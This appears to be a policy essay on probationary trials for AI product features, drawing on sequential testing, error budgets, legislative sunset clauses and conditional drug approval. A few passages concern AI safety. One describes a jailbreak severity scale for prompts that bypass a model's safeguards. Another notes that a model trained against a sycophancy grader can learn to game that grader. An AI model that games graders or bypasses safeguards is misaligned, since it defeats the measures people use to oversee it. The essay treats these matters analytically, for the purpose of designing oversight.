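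Steadier heartbeats, like thumbs-up ratings, were a convenient but misleading measure. The board could detect the harm because it counted deaths and had a comparison group. A company that wanted similar protection would keep its comparison group for the whole trial and let outsiders see both groups' results each week. The product team would see only what it needed to fix faults, so it couldn't adjust its arguments to the latest results.

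### A sequential test, worked through

For rare incidents, a company can update its evidence after every session. The tool-use criterion in the table does this with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect supplies without testing more items than necessary.

The company first chooses two incident rates, here an acceptable 1 in 10,000 sessions and an unacceptable 3 in 10,000. It also chooses two error rates: a 5% chance of withdrawing a feature whose true rate is acceptable, and a 10% chance of passing one whose true rate is unacceptable. It then keeps a running score, the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the data than the acceptable one does. After *n* sessions with *k* incidents, the score is

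*k* × ln(0.0003 / 0.0001) + (*n* − *k*) × ln(0.9997 / 0.9999).

An incident is three times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one, so each incident adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. A clean session is slightly less probable at the unacceptable rate and subtracts about 0.0002. The company withdraws the feature if the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.89, where the data are 18 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. It passes the feature if the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or about −2.25.

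Five incidents in 10,000 sessions give a score of 3.49, so the company withdraws the feature. Four give 2.39, and the trial continues. With no incidents, the feature passes after about 11,250 sessions.

| Incidents so far | Score at 10,000 sessions | Withdraw if they all occur within | Otherwise pass after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | Not possible | 11,250 sessions |
| 1 | −0.90 | Not possible | 16,750 |
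| 2 | 0.20 | Not possible | 22,250 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 2,000 sessions | 27,750 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 7,500 | 33,200 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 13,000 | 38,700 |

The sequential test needs roughly 20,000 sessions on average if the true rate is either of the two rates. A single check at the end, with the same error rates, would need about 39,000 sessions, with withdrawal at eight incidents. If the true rate lies between the two, such as 2 in 10,000, the sequential test may take longer and could lead to either keeping or withdrawing the feature.

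The test can also finish too soon. If 1,000 trial users have 10,000 sessions a day, a clean feature passes on the second day, too early to reveal any slow harm. The company could restart the test every week, but 13 weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 49% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep that chance near 5%, the company would have to lower each test's rate to about 0.4%. That raises the withdrawal line from 2.89 to 5.46, so crossing it would take seven incidents in 10,000 sessions instead of five.

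Like the rule of three, the test assumes that sessions are independent. One bug could cause five incidents in an afternoon, so the company should decide before launch whether those count as five or one. Counting all five is safer for users, but the feature will then cross the withdrawal threshold by chance more often than the stated 5%.

### Error budgets and severity levels

Software operations teams often use a simpler rule. A team promises, for example, that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, equivalent to about 43 minutes of complete outage. The team can release changes as fast as it likes until the budget runs out, then it stops releasing and repairs the existing software. Many teams also set an alarm for using the budget too quickly, such as at 14.4 times the sustainable rate, which would use up a 30-day budget in 50 hours.

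An error budget suits failures that are minor and interchangeable. A memory feature could reasonably have a monthly allowance for recommending restaurants in the wrong town. An allowance for leaking medical details would be inappropriate, because a team with budget left near the end of the month could treat the next few leaks as permitted. Exhausting the budget also stops only new changes and leaves the faulty feature running. To make the budget a withdrawal criterion, the company would have to add a rule, such as withdrawing any feature that exceeds its budget twice in the trial period.

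A company needs some way to rank serious failures. Anthropic has proposed one for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It began the work after suspending two models in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) set out four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. In a later draft, Anthropic scores each question and adds up the scores to produce a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one before. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

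The level therefore depends on what other tools can do at the time. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way is reasonable when the worry is what attackers gain, but it would make no sense for memory, because a leaked diagnosis does just as much damage if rival assistants leak diagnoses too.

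Anthropic's scale provides a way to measure jailbreaks, but Anthropic has announced a response only for the top level. As soon as it confirms a jailbreak at that level, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations, which could be much milder than withdrawal. A feature trial would need a fixed action for each level. For example, one leaked diagnosis could end the trial the same day, unrequested emails could be counted in the sequential test, and bad restaurant advice could count against a monthly budget.

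### Surprises

Criteria fixed before launch can cover only harms somebody thought of. If OpenAI had written some for the April 2025 update, they would probably have covered crashes, dangerous content and user ratings, and the update would have passed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A published list could even make things worse if the product team answered every unexpected complaint by saying that the feature hadn't met the criteria for withdrawal.

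The best reply is to treat the criteria as a minimum. Under Anthropic's draft scale, staff can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. Likewise, a company would have to withdraw a feature that meets a criterion, and could withdraw it at any other time. It could add or tighten criteria during the trial but never loosen them. It would have to accept that some withdrawals will look like overreactions afterwards.

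This discretion only helps if somebody uses it. OpenAI was free to hold back the GPT-4o update, and its own experts had given it a reason to, but it gave more weight to good numbers. A company could make such doubts harder to dismiss by requiring the holder of the reversal right to answer each one in writing within two days. It could also look for problems that aren't on anybody's list. Sheahan describes using reasoning models to search for failures in the way users respond, which could reveal such problems. Reviewers could then read a sample of the conversations this search flags every week and ask whether any problem deserves its own criterion.

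### Gaming

A product team that wants to keep its feature can meet the criteria without making the feature safer. It might record a leak as a "user misunderstanding", hide the button for reporting problems, or delay confirming an incident until the probation has ended. Most of these tricks require the team to control the incident count, so having independent reviewers do the counting prevents many of them. The company can discourage delay by counting every unresolved report as an incident until someone shows otherwise.

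Training can also make a measure unreliable. In developing GPT-5, OpenAI used an automated grader to score answers for sycophancy and rewarded the model for scoring well. That is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but a model trained against one grader may learn to give answers which that grader wrongly scores well. If the same grader is then used for a withdrawal criterion, the score can improve more than the behaviour does. The trial should use a different grader or human raters.

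*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a less obvious trick, in which a provider passes a test by combining systems that would each fail it. Suppose a company must withdraw its memory feature if more than 2.5% of recollections are wrong in either English or Spanish. Version A is wrong 1% of the time in English and 3% in Spanish, and version B is the reverse. Either version alone would fail, but if the company randomly assigns half its users to each, the average in each language is 2% and the feature passes. Half of the Spanish speakers would still be using version A, which is wrong 3% of the time in Spanish.

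Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can deter every failing provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. (As a technical condition, the set of failing systems must also include its boundary.) A limit on one overall rate meets this requirement, because the average of two rates above the limit is also above it, but a checklist of separate limits usually doesn't. The regulator can either ban the mixtures too, which loses some compliant providers, or replace the checklist with a weighted average, which may hide a badly served group.

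A company running its own trial has an easier solution. It knows which version each user had, so it can apply the criteria to each version separately and withdraw any that fails. An outside auditor would need the same records to check this, because the combined results alone would show 2% in both languages and give no reason to object.

Singh and colleagues also reverse the usual burden of proof by charging a provider an entry fee that it can earn back only as evidence of compliance accumulates. They tested this with two image models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. The model that relied heavily on whether the background was water or land never recovered its fee of 15, while the one that relied on the background less reached the maximum payment of 250. The same principle can be applied without money by letting the feature expire unless there is good evidence for keeping it. The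 product team would then gain nothing by hiding the report button or sampling fewer conversations.

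## Setting what happens when the trial ends: lessons from sunset clauses

Withdrawal criteria cover trials that go clearly wrong. Many trials will end with no criterion met, a few worrying reports and a product team already busy with its next feature. If nobody decides by the last day, the expiry default determines whether the feature lapses or stays. Legislatures have 50 years of experience with this choice, and their record suggests that setting an expiry date achieves little on its own.

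### Who has to act

| | Lapses unless renewed | Stays unless withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The product team, to get a renewal | Whoever is worried, to get a withdrawal |
| Who gains from delay | People who want the feature gone | People who want to keep it |
| Effect of missing evidence | The feature ends | The feature continues |
| Typical mistake | Users lose a good feature | Users keep a harmful one |

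The harm from each of the two mistakes depends on the feature. In the earlier worked example, a feature was good with probability 0.8, a good one gained 10 per period, and a bad one lost 30 or 50. Suppose the company reaches no decision in 30% of its trials, whatever the quality of the feature. If features lapse by default, it loses a good one in 24% of trials, for an average loss of 2.4 per period. If they stay by default, it keeps a bad one in 6% of trials, for an average loss of 1.8 if a bad feature loses 30 and 3.0 if it loses 50.

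But a harmful feature kept by mistake will probably take longer to correct than a good one that lapses by accident. The product team will quickly ask for a good memory feature back, whereas the victims of a harmful one may not know what caused the harm, and nobody's job depends on removing it. If the good feature returns after one period and the harmful one stays for three, the losses are 2.4 and 5.4 respectively, even with the smaller loss figure. Lapsing is therefore the better default for most features on trial. An exception would be a feature whose sudden absence is dangerous, such as one that warns users about fraudulent payments.

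### What happened to the state sunset laws

A sunset clause ends a law, programme or agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* identifies two parts in the typical sunset law, a threat of termination that forces lawmakers to act and a framework for reviewing past performance. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental rules, which apply to a limited group for a limited time so that lawmakers can learn from the results. A probationary release combines a sunset clause with an experimental rule.

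Scholars disagree about how much lawmakers learn from temporary laws. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that lawmakers should usually prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk. Kysar (2011) replied that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and 35 other American states had followed by 1981. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that these laws had ended more than 325 state bodies by January 1989. Ending agencies didn't necessarily make government smaller, since Florida ended 90 but created 104.

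By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. The political scientist Richard Kearney, in a survey quoted in McMurtry's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2008), blamed the cost and time of reviews, lobbying by interested groups, low public participation and disappointment at how few agencies closed. South Carolina dropped its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they saved. In 20 years, its auditors had carried out 117 reviews and recommended 15 terminations, but only two minor agencies had closed, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

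Later figures also show that most bodies survive review. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counted 505 recent reviews in 11 states, of which 104, or 21%, ended in elimination. Ohio accounted for 79 of those because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share was about 11%, and four states eliminated nothing in 48 reviews.

Reviews can be useful even if they eliminate few agencies, since most agencies may deserve to survive. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes, five without, two abolitions and one deferral. But they cite a study that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. For a company, these results mean that an expiry date is more likely to lead to a feature being modified than withdrawn.

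### Texas

Texas has one of the most active sunset programmes. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright (7% of the number of reviews) and another 54 whose work was transferred or merged (9%). McMurtry reports that in 2008 the commission claimed 54 abolitions and 12 consolidations. The number of abolitions can hardly have fallen since then, so the commission has presumably reclassified some of them. The commission also estimates that it returns $17 for every $1 it costs, but it has an obvious interest in a high figure.

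Agencies do sometimes get abolished, though. In 2025 the Texas Legislature declined to pass a bill continuing the state's Lottery Commission, which the reviewers had found too passive in critical functions, and the agency ceased to exist on September 1. The lottery itself continued, because a separate law moved it to the state's licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029. This may have been a sensible reform, but a company could use the same manoeuvre to evade an expiry clause, ending "memory" in May and relaunching it as "personal context" in June. The clause therefore has to describe what the feature does, not just name it.

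### Two surveillance powers

US surveillance law provides examples of both routine renewal and real lapse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect the targets' messages with Americans, and can search them without a warrant. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

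Some of these renewals brought real changes. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it added the FBI's internal approval rules for searches about Americans. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had already begun tightening its rules, so the new law can't account for the whole drop, but the approaching deadline probably encouraged those earlier changes too.

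In April 2026, the routine renewal of Section 702 failed. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports that House leaders could not pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the power to April 30. Hours before that deadline, Congress added another 45 days, with the House voting 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). Section 702 expired on June 12.

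But collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raised the possibility that companies would stop cooperating, but the clause also preserves their duty to comply and their protection from lawsuits. Unless Congress restores the power first, the surveillance will end more than nine months after the law expired.

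In November the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to renew the surveillance powers. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed one without major reforms. Some supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. As of December 4, Congress had not settled whether to renew the powers.

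Section 215 of the Patriot Act ended more definitively. It let the FBI obtain court orders for business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. Congress extended it several times, then let it lapse in March 2020. The Senate passed a renewal that May, but the House didn't agree to it, and Congress never restored the power. The FBI returned to a narrower law from before 2001, but could still use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

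*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a possible explanation for why Congress kept renewing Section 702 but abandoned Section 215. In its model, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply without the temporary one. Without Section 702, the government would generally need a court order for each target, and it had about 350,000 targets in 2025. After Section 215 lapsed, the government still had a weaker but usable way to get records. These two cases fit the model but are too few to establish it.

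The same reasoning applies to the fallback in a feature trial. If a company neglects the version of its assistant without memory, letting memory lapse will look unacceptable by day 90, even if memory has performed badly. The transition rules also matter, because if memory ended for new users but current users could keep it indefinitely, most of the harm could continue after the feature had officially expired.

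### Dicamba's four approvals

Farmers have used the weedkiller dicamba since the 1960s. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to let farmers spray it over soybeans and cotton genetically engineered to survive it. In warm weather, dicamba can evaporate after it is sprayed and drift onto a neighbour's crops. The EPA has approved spraying over these crops four times, always with an end date.

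| Approval | Planned end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Late 2018 | The EPA renewed it |
| 2018 | December 2020 | A federal appeals court struck it down in June 2020 |
| 2020 | December 2025 | A federal court in Arizona struck it down in February 2024 |
| February 2026 | After the 2027 growing season | Opponents sued within two weeks |

The EPA renewed dicamba's approval at the first end date, with some extra restrictions, even though University of Missouri researchers estimated that it had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017. The renewal also helped the agency avoid a ruling on the 2016 approval. Opponents had already challenged that approval, but the judges dismissed their case as moot because the new approval had replaced it.

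Courts ended the next two approvals before they expired. Both times, the EPA let farmers use existing stocks for part of the season, so 2025 was the only year since 2017 in which nobody could legally spray dicamba over these crops.

The 2026 dicamba approval covers two growing seasons. The EPA says that the approval halves the maximum application rate and that the agency will "adjust course quickly" if new information emerges. The National Family Farm Coalition (2026) objects that it drops both an earlier ban on spraying after June and a 100-foot buffer to protect endangered species. Jenkins (2026), in *Groups Sue EPA Over New Dicamba Labels*, reported that opponents had asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down the approval. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that all three earlier approvals were also litigated.

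Each end date gave the EPA a chance to stop allowing dicamba, but the agency was judging its own earlier decision, and outsiders had to force it to act. The lesson for AI features is that renewal shouldn't erase unresolved complaints. If users have reported 12 possible leaks by May 29 and reviewers have settled only five, the other seven should count in the next period.

### What makes a review matter

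Kearney found that the states that gave up, apart from Illinois, had legislatures with little capacity for intensive reviews. Part-time legislators with few professional staff couldn't investigate dozens of agencies properly. By contrast, the Texas commission employs its own reviewers, who must verify what each agency says about itself. Its public members can't be lobbyists or people those agencies regulate. A company needs the same separation, because if the product team writes the only analysis of its own feature, whoever makes the decision will have little basis for refusing.

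Texas also requires the evidence well before the deadline. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), agencies due for review in 2027 had to submit self-evaluations by September 2025. The commission must publish its report before January 2027 and hold hearings before February, and the Legislature then has until June to act. An agency that hasn't been renewed by then can't get more time by asking for another study, and has up to a year to shut down. Any renewal lasts at most 12 years.

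Short extensions undermine this discipline. The two extensions of Section 702 gave Congress about eight more weeks, during which it settled none of the main disputes. If ten more days are always available, neither side has much reason to make its best offer. A 1999 federal sunset bill would have required a supermajority of both houses to postpone an agency's abolition and limited the postponement to two years. The bill never became law, but a company could likewise make an extension harder to get than a renewal.

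### Uncertainty and last-minute bargaining

Expiry dates have a drawback when they apply to something essential, because the deadline then mostly gives bargaining power to anyone willing to risk a lapse. Few Texans probably wanted to abolish their Department of Transportation, but when its sunset bill failed in 2009, the state needed a special legislative session to keep the department running, according to the Texas Comptroller.

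People can use this power for good or bad ends. Supporters of a warrant requirement would say that the threat to Section 702 is the only reason the government is listening to them. But Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the national intelligence office temporarily. That choice was relevant to whether Democrats could trust the people using Section 702, but it wasn't evidence of how well Section 702 had worked. Similarly, a company's product team might offer to delay a shopping agent in return for keeping the memory feature. Requiring written reasons that refer only to the trial's results would make such deals harder, though it wouldn't prevent them.

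Uncertainty is a stronger objection for business customers, who may not build on a feature that could be withdrawn in May. Their caution reduces lock-in, which makes the feature easier to withdraw, but the company also learns less from the trial about business use. Ranchordás has argued that temporary rules need not undermine legal certainty, and an end date known from the start is easier to plan around than an unannounced withdrawal. A company can reduce the remaining uncertainty by announcing its decision before the last day of the trial.

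### An expiry clause for the memory trial

For the invented memory trial, the clause could read:

1. **Expiry.** Memory switches off for every user at the end of May 29 unless the company has published a signed renewal. A missed meeting or an unresolved disagreement is not a renewal.
2. **Scope.** "Memory" means any function that carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones, whatever its name. After a lapse, the company may offer such a function only under a new trial with new published criteria.
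3. **Evidence.** The product team must hand over its evidence by May 1. Reviewers outside that team, with their own access to the records, must publish a report by May 15 and update the incident counts on May 26. If required evidence is missing, the company may not renew.
4. **Decision.** The head of safety must publish a provisional decision by May 22, with reasons that answer the report's findings, and confirm or reverse it after the May 26 update.
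5. **Extension.** The company may extend the trial once, to June 28 at the latest. The reviewers must first name a question that 30 more days could answer and explain how they would answer it. The company may not extend if memory has met a withdrawal criterion, and may not add users during an extension.
6. **Renewal.** A renewal lasts at most 12 months and then expires under the same rules. Unresolved incident reports carry over into the new period.
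7. **After expiry.** The assistant stops using all notes immediately, and the company follows the same export and deletion steps as after a withdrawal.
8. **Changes.** After March 1, the company may change this clause only to make it stricter.

The 12-month limit requires a second review once slow harms have had time to appear, though the company will also face more lock-in by then. The ban on new users during an extension gives a product team that wants more users a reason to deliver its evidence on time.

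Engineers should set the memory feature to turn off on a timer and test the timer during the February drill. If an employee has to remember to turn the feature off, in practice it will stay unless someone withdraws it, even with a sunset clause.

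## Getting the promised evidence: lessons from conditional drug approval

The expiry clause for the memory trial bars the company from renewing memory if required evidence is missing, but someone still has to produce that evidence. Drug regulators have faced this problem since 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving some drugs early in return for a promised study. Companies completed most of these studies, but some took most of a decade, and many didn't measure how long patients lived.

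### How accelerated approval works

To win regular approval, a company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. If a disease develops slowly, this can take many years. Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on a surrogate measure instead, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, if the measure is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The process, as set out in the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), is for drugs that treat serious conditions better than existing treatments do:

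1. The company tests the drug and measures its effect on the surrogate, often in a small trial without a comparison group.
2. The FDA approves the drug for a specific use, called an indication. The label has to explain what remains uncertain.
3. By the approval date, the FDA sets conditions for a confirmatory study, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company reports its progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes this information.
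4. If the study confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. The FDA may withdraw the approval if the study fails, if the company doesn't pursue it diligently, if other evidence counts against the drug, or if the company advertises it misleadingly.

Some surrogates work very well. For HIV drugs, the FDA first accepted a fall in the amount of virus in the blood over 24 weeks, and treated one lasting 48 weeks as confirmation. It now considers the measure reliable enough for regular approval. Cancer surrogates are less reliable. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes their link with survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

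Unlike a probationary release, accelerated approval has no end date. If the study is late, the drug stays on sale until the company gives up the approval or the FDA withdraws it.

### Makena and Avastin

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those taking it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. Later birth was the surrogate for the hoped-for benefit, healthier babies.

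The confirmatory study had already started, but once the drug was on sale, few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited mostly abroad and didn't finish the study until 2018. Among the 1,708 women in the study, 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on the placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. In the Makena group, 5.6% of babies died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

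In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. FDA staff proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company used its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022. Covis, which owned the drug by then, argued that most participants in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the Americans in the first trial. It offered to limit Makena to women at higher risk while it ran another study. Some patients and doctors wanted to keep the only approved treatment, especially for Black women, who have a higher rate of premature birth. Others replied that these women deserved a drug that worked. FDA staff had looked for a group that clearly benefited and found none. The advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew Makena on April 6, 2023.

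Makena kept its approval for 146 months. Of these, 97 passed before the company announced the study's results, another 19 passed before the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval, and the withdrawal procedure took the remaining 30. Even if the procedure had been instant, the drug would have been on sale for almost ten years.

With Avastin, the evidence came sooner, but the two sides disagreed about what counted as a benefit. The FDA's *Withdrawn* lists the drug's approval for advanced breast cancer on February 22, 2008 and the withdrawal of that approval on November 18, 2011. In the first trial, Avastin delayed cancer growth by about five and a half months, but patients did not live longer. In two later trials, the delay was roughly one to three months, and again survival did not improve.

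The FDA proposed withdrawal in December 2010 and held a hearing the following June. Women with advanced cancer testified that Avastin was keeping them alive. Its maker, Genentech, argued that slowing the disease was itself worthwhile, and wanted to keep the approval while it tried to identify the patients who benefited most. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, accepted that some women might have benefited, but nobody could tell which ones, and all of them faced risks such as severe bleeding. European regulators kept a similar approval. The FDA and Genentech could have avoided some of this dispute by agreeing in 2008 on how long the drug had to delay the disease's progression in the later trials.

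The FDA withdrew only Avastin's approval for breast cancer. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer, though insurers had more reason to refuse to pay.

### The 2022 reform and its use

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory study be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards, and a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Previously the law gave the company a right to a hearing but did not otherwise define the withdrawal procedure, as Troutman (2024) explains. Now the company gets a written explanation, a meeting and an appeal to the commissioner or to a deputy who took no part in the proposed withdrawal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for a meeting of outside advisers only if the advisers haven't already considered the matter.

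The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The confirmatory study had missed its main target and suggested that patients on the drug might die sooner. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count 231 days, or about 7 months, from the proposal in July 2023 to the final decision in February 2024, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. The company asked to keep Pepaxto on the market, perhaps for fewer patients, while it ran more studies. The official who decided the appeal refused, partly because of what had happened with Avastin.

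Pepaxto was an easy test, though, because outside advisers had voted 14 to 2 against it before the procedure began and the company had already stopped selling it in the United States. Even so, the final decision came almost five months after the appeal meeting. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the law calls the procedure "expedited" but sets no deadlines for its steps.

The FDA has also used its influence before approval. It refused to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, because the confirmatory trial was still in its dose-finding stage, according to MedPath's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials*. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) describes the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on when it would consider a study under way.

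The reform hasn't ended the delays. On September 30, 2026, the FDA withdrew approval of Zepzelca for patients whose lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug had been available for that use for more than six years. The same month, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that many studies the FDA had ordered after approving drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue.

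Drug companies can also avoid these duties by getting regular approval from the start. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. The researchers worried that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little, while approvals based on trials without a comparison group were becoming more common. An AI company could similarly avoid probation by calling a new feature an ordinary update.

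### What became of the approvals

The fullest recent count for cancer drugs, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025), covers all 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. Nine of the 31 withdrawn indications were withdrawn because there were no confirmatory data.

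Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory study was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs also converted to full approval nearly two years earlier when the study had already started. Some of the difference may be because better-organised companies start their studies earlier. But starting a study earlier also shortens the wait for its results, so requiring an early start makes sense even if it has no other effect.

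Tibau and colleagues also graded the original trials on a standard scale of clinical benefit, and 66% of those they could grade showed only a low benefit. The indications supported by these low-benefit trials had more than four times the odds of later withdrawal. A company whose feature has a borderline result before launch should therefore expect a higher chance of having to withdraw it, and prepare for that.

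*Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* covers drugs of all kinds from 1992 to 2025 and gives similar proportions, with 60% confirmed, 14% withdrawn and 26% still under study. The median time to regular approval fell from 46 months before 2015 to 34 months since then, but the recent figure leaves out every study that hasn't finished, so the drop may not reflect real progress. Companies with approvals from 2021 to 2025 expect to need a median of 47 months.

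Manufacturers requested 92% of the withdrawals, many of them under pressure. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* attributes most of 20 voluntary withdrawals to a campaign by the FDA's cancer office, so the power to force a withdrawal probably matters most as a threat.

Conversion doesn't prove that a drug extends life. According to Naci and colleagues, more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogates again in the confirmatory trial. They cite an earlier count, covering 1992 to 2017, that found longer survival for only 20% of cancer indications. Their own study followed older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who took cancer drugs for 90 indications approved between 2012 and 2020. About 143,000 patients took drugs for indications that the FDA later converted, but only about 81,000 took drugs for indications with a proven survival gain.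 So at least 43% of the patients in the converted group took a drug for an indication with no proven survival gain. Some of these drugs may have improved quality of life, which the study didn't measure.

A late study breaks the company's promise, and it is also a mild warning about the product. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that cancer indications with a proven survival gain reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. For indications with a proven gain in quality of life, the median was 2.3 years, compared with 4.2 for the others. Large benefits are easier to detect quickly, and companies have good reason to report them early.

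### The case for early access

Patients with a fatal disease may die while a company completes a longer trial. The best evidence for accelerated approval is that it got some very good drugs to these patients in time. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave the about 179,000 Medicare patients in their study 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, an average of around five months each.

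Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, while 17% of patients took drugs for indications that were later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These estimates come from a model that extrapolates from clinical trials, whose participants are often healthier than ordinary patients.

A defender of the scheme could reasonably answer that nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter so much. If the FDA had refused all 90, it would have spared 30,000 people a drug that didn't work out, but tens of thousands of years of life would have been lost. This argument supports approving the drugs early, but it doesn't support letting the confirmatory studies run late. With faster studies, nearly all the benefit would have remained and fewer people would have taken drugs that didn't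 work.

### Europe, Japan and Germany

Three other schemes set an end date, so approval lapses unless someone acts. The table compares them with the American scheme. The US outcomes come from Tibau and colleagues. The EU outcomes come from *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese outcomes from *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025), and the German outcomes from *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track*.

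| | United States | European Union | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered by the figures | Cancer indications | Cancer medicines | Cell and gene therapies | Health apps |
| Trial period | No end date | One year, renewable | Up to seven years, extendable | 12 months, extendable to 24 |
| Expiry default | Stays | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Confirmed | 102 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Withdrawn or removed | 31 | 2 | 2 | Up to 8 |
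| Unresolved | 34 | 14 | 2 | 21 |
| Date of count | August 2024 | March 2025 | November 2024 | July 2024 |

The European figures cover only approvals from 2017 to 2022, so companies had less time to finish their studies than in the American count. Even so, annual renewal doesn't seem to have forced quick decisions, since the median time to conversion or withdrawal was about four and a half years. Four of the 14 medicines still on conditional approval had passed the last deadline for their promised evidence. One of these, trastuzumab deruxtecan, was three years overdue, yet Tibau and colleagues call this breast cancer drug transformative, so late evidence doesn't always mean the drug is bad.

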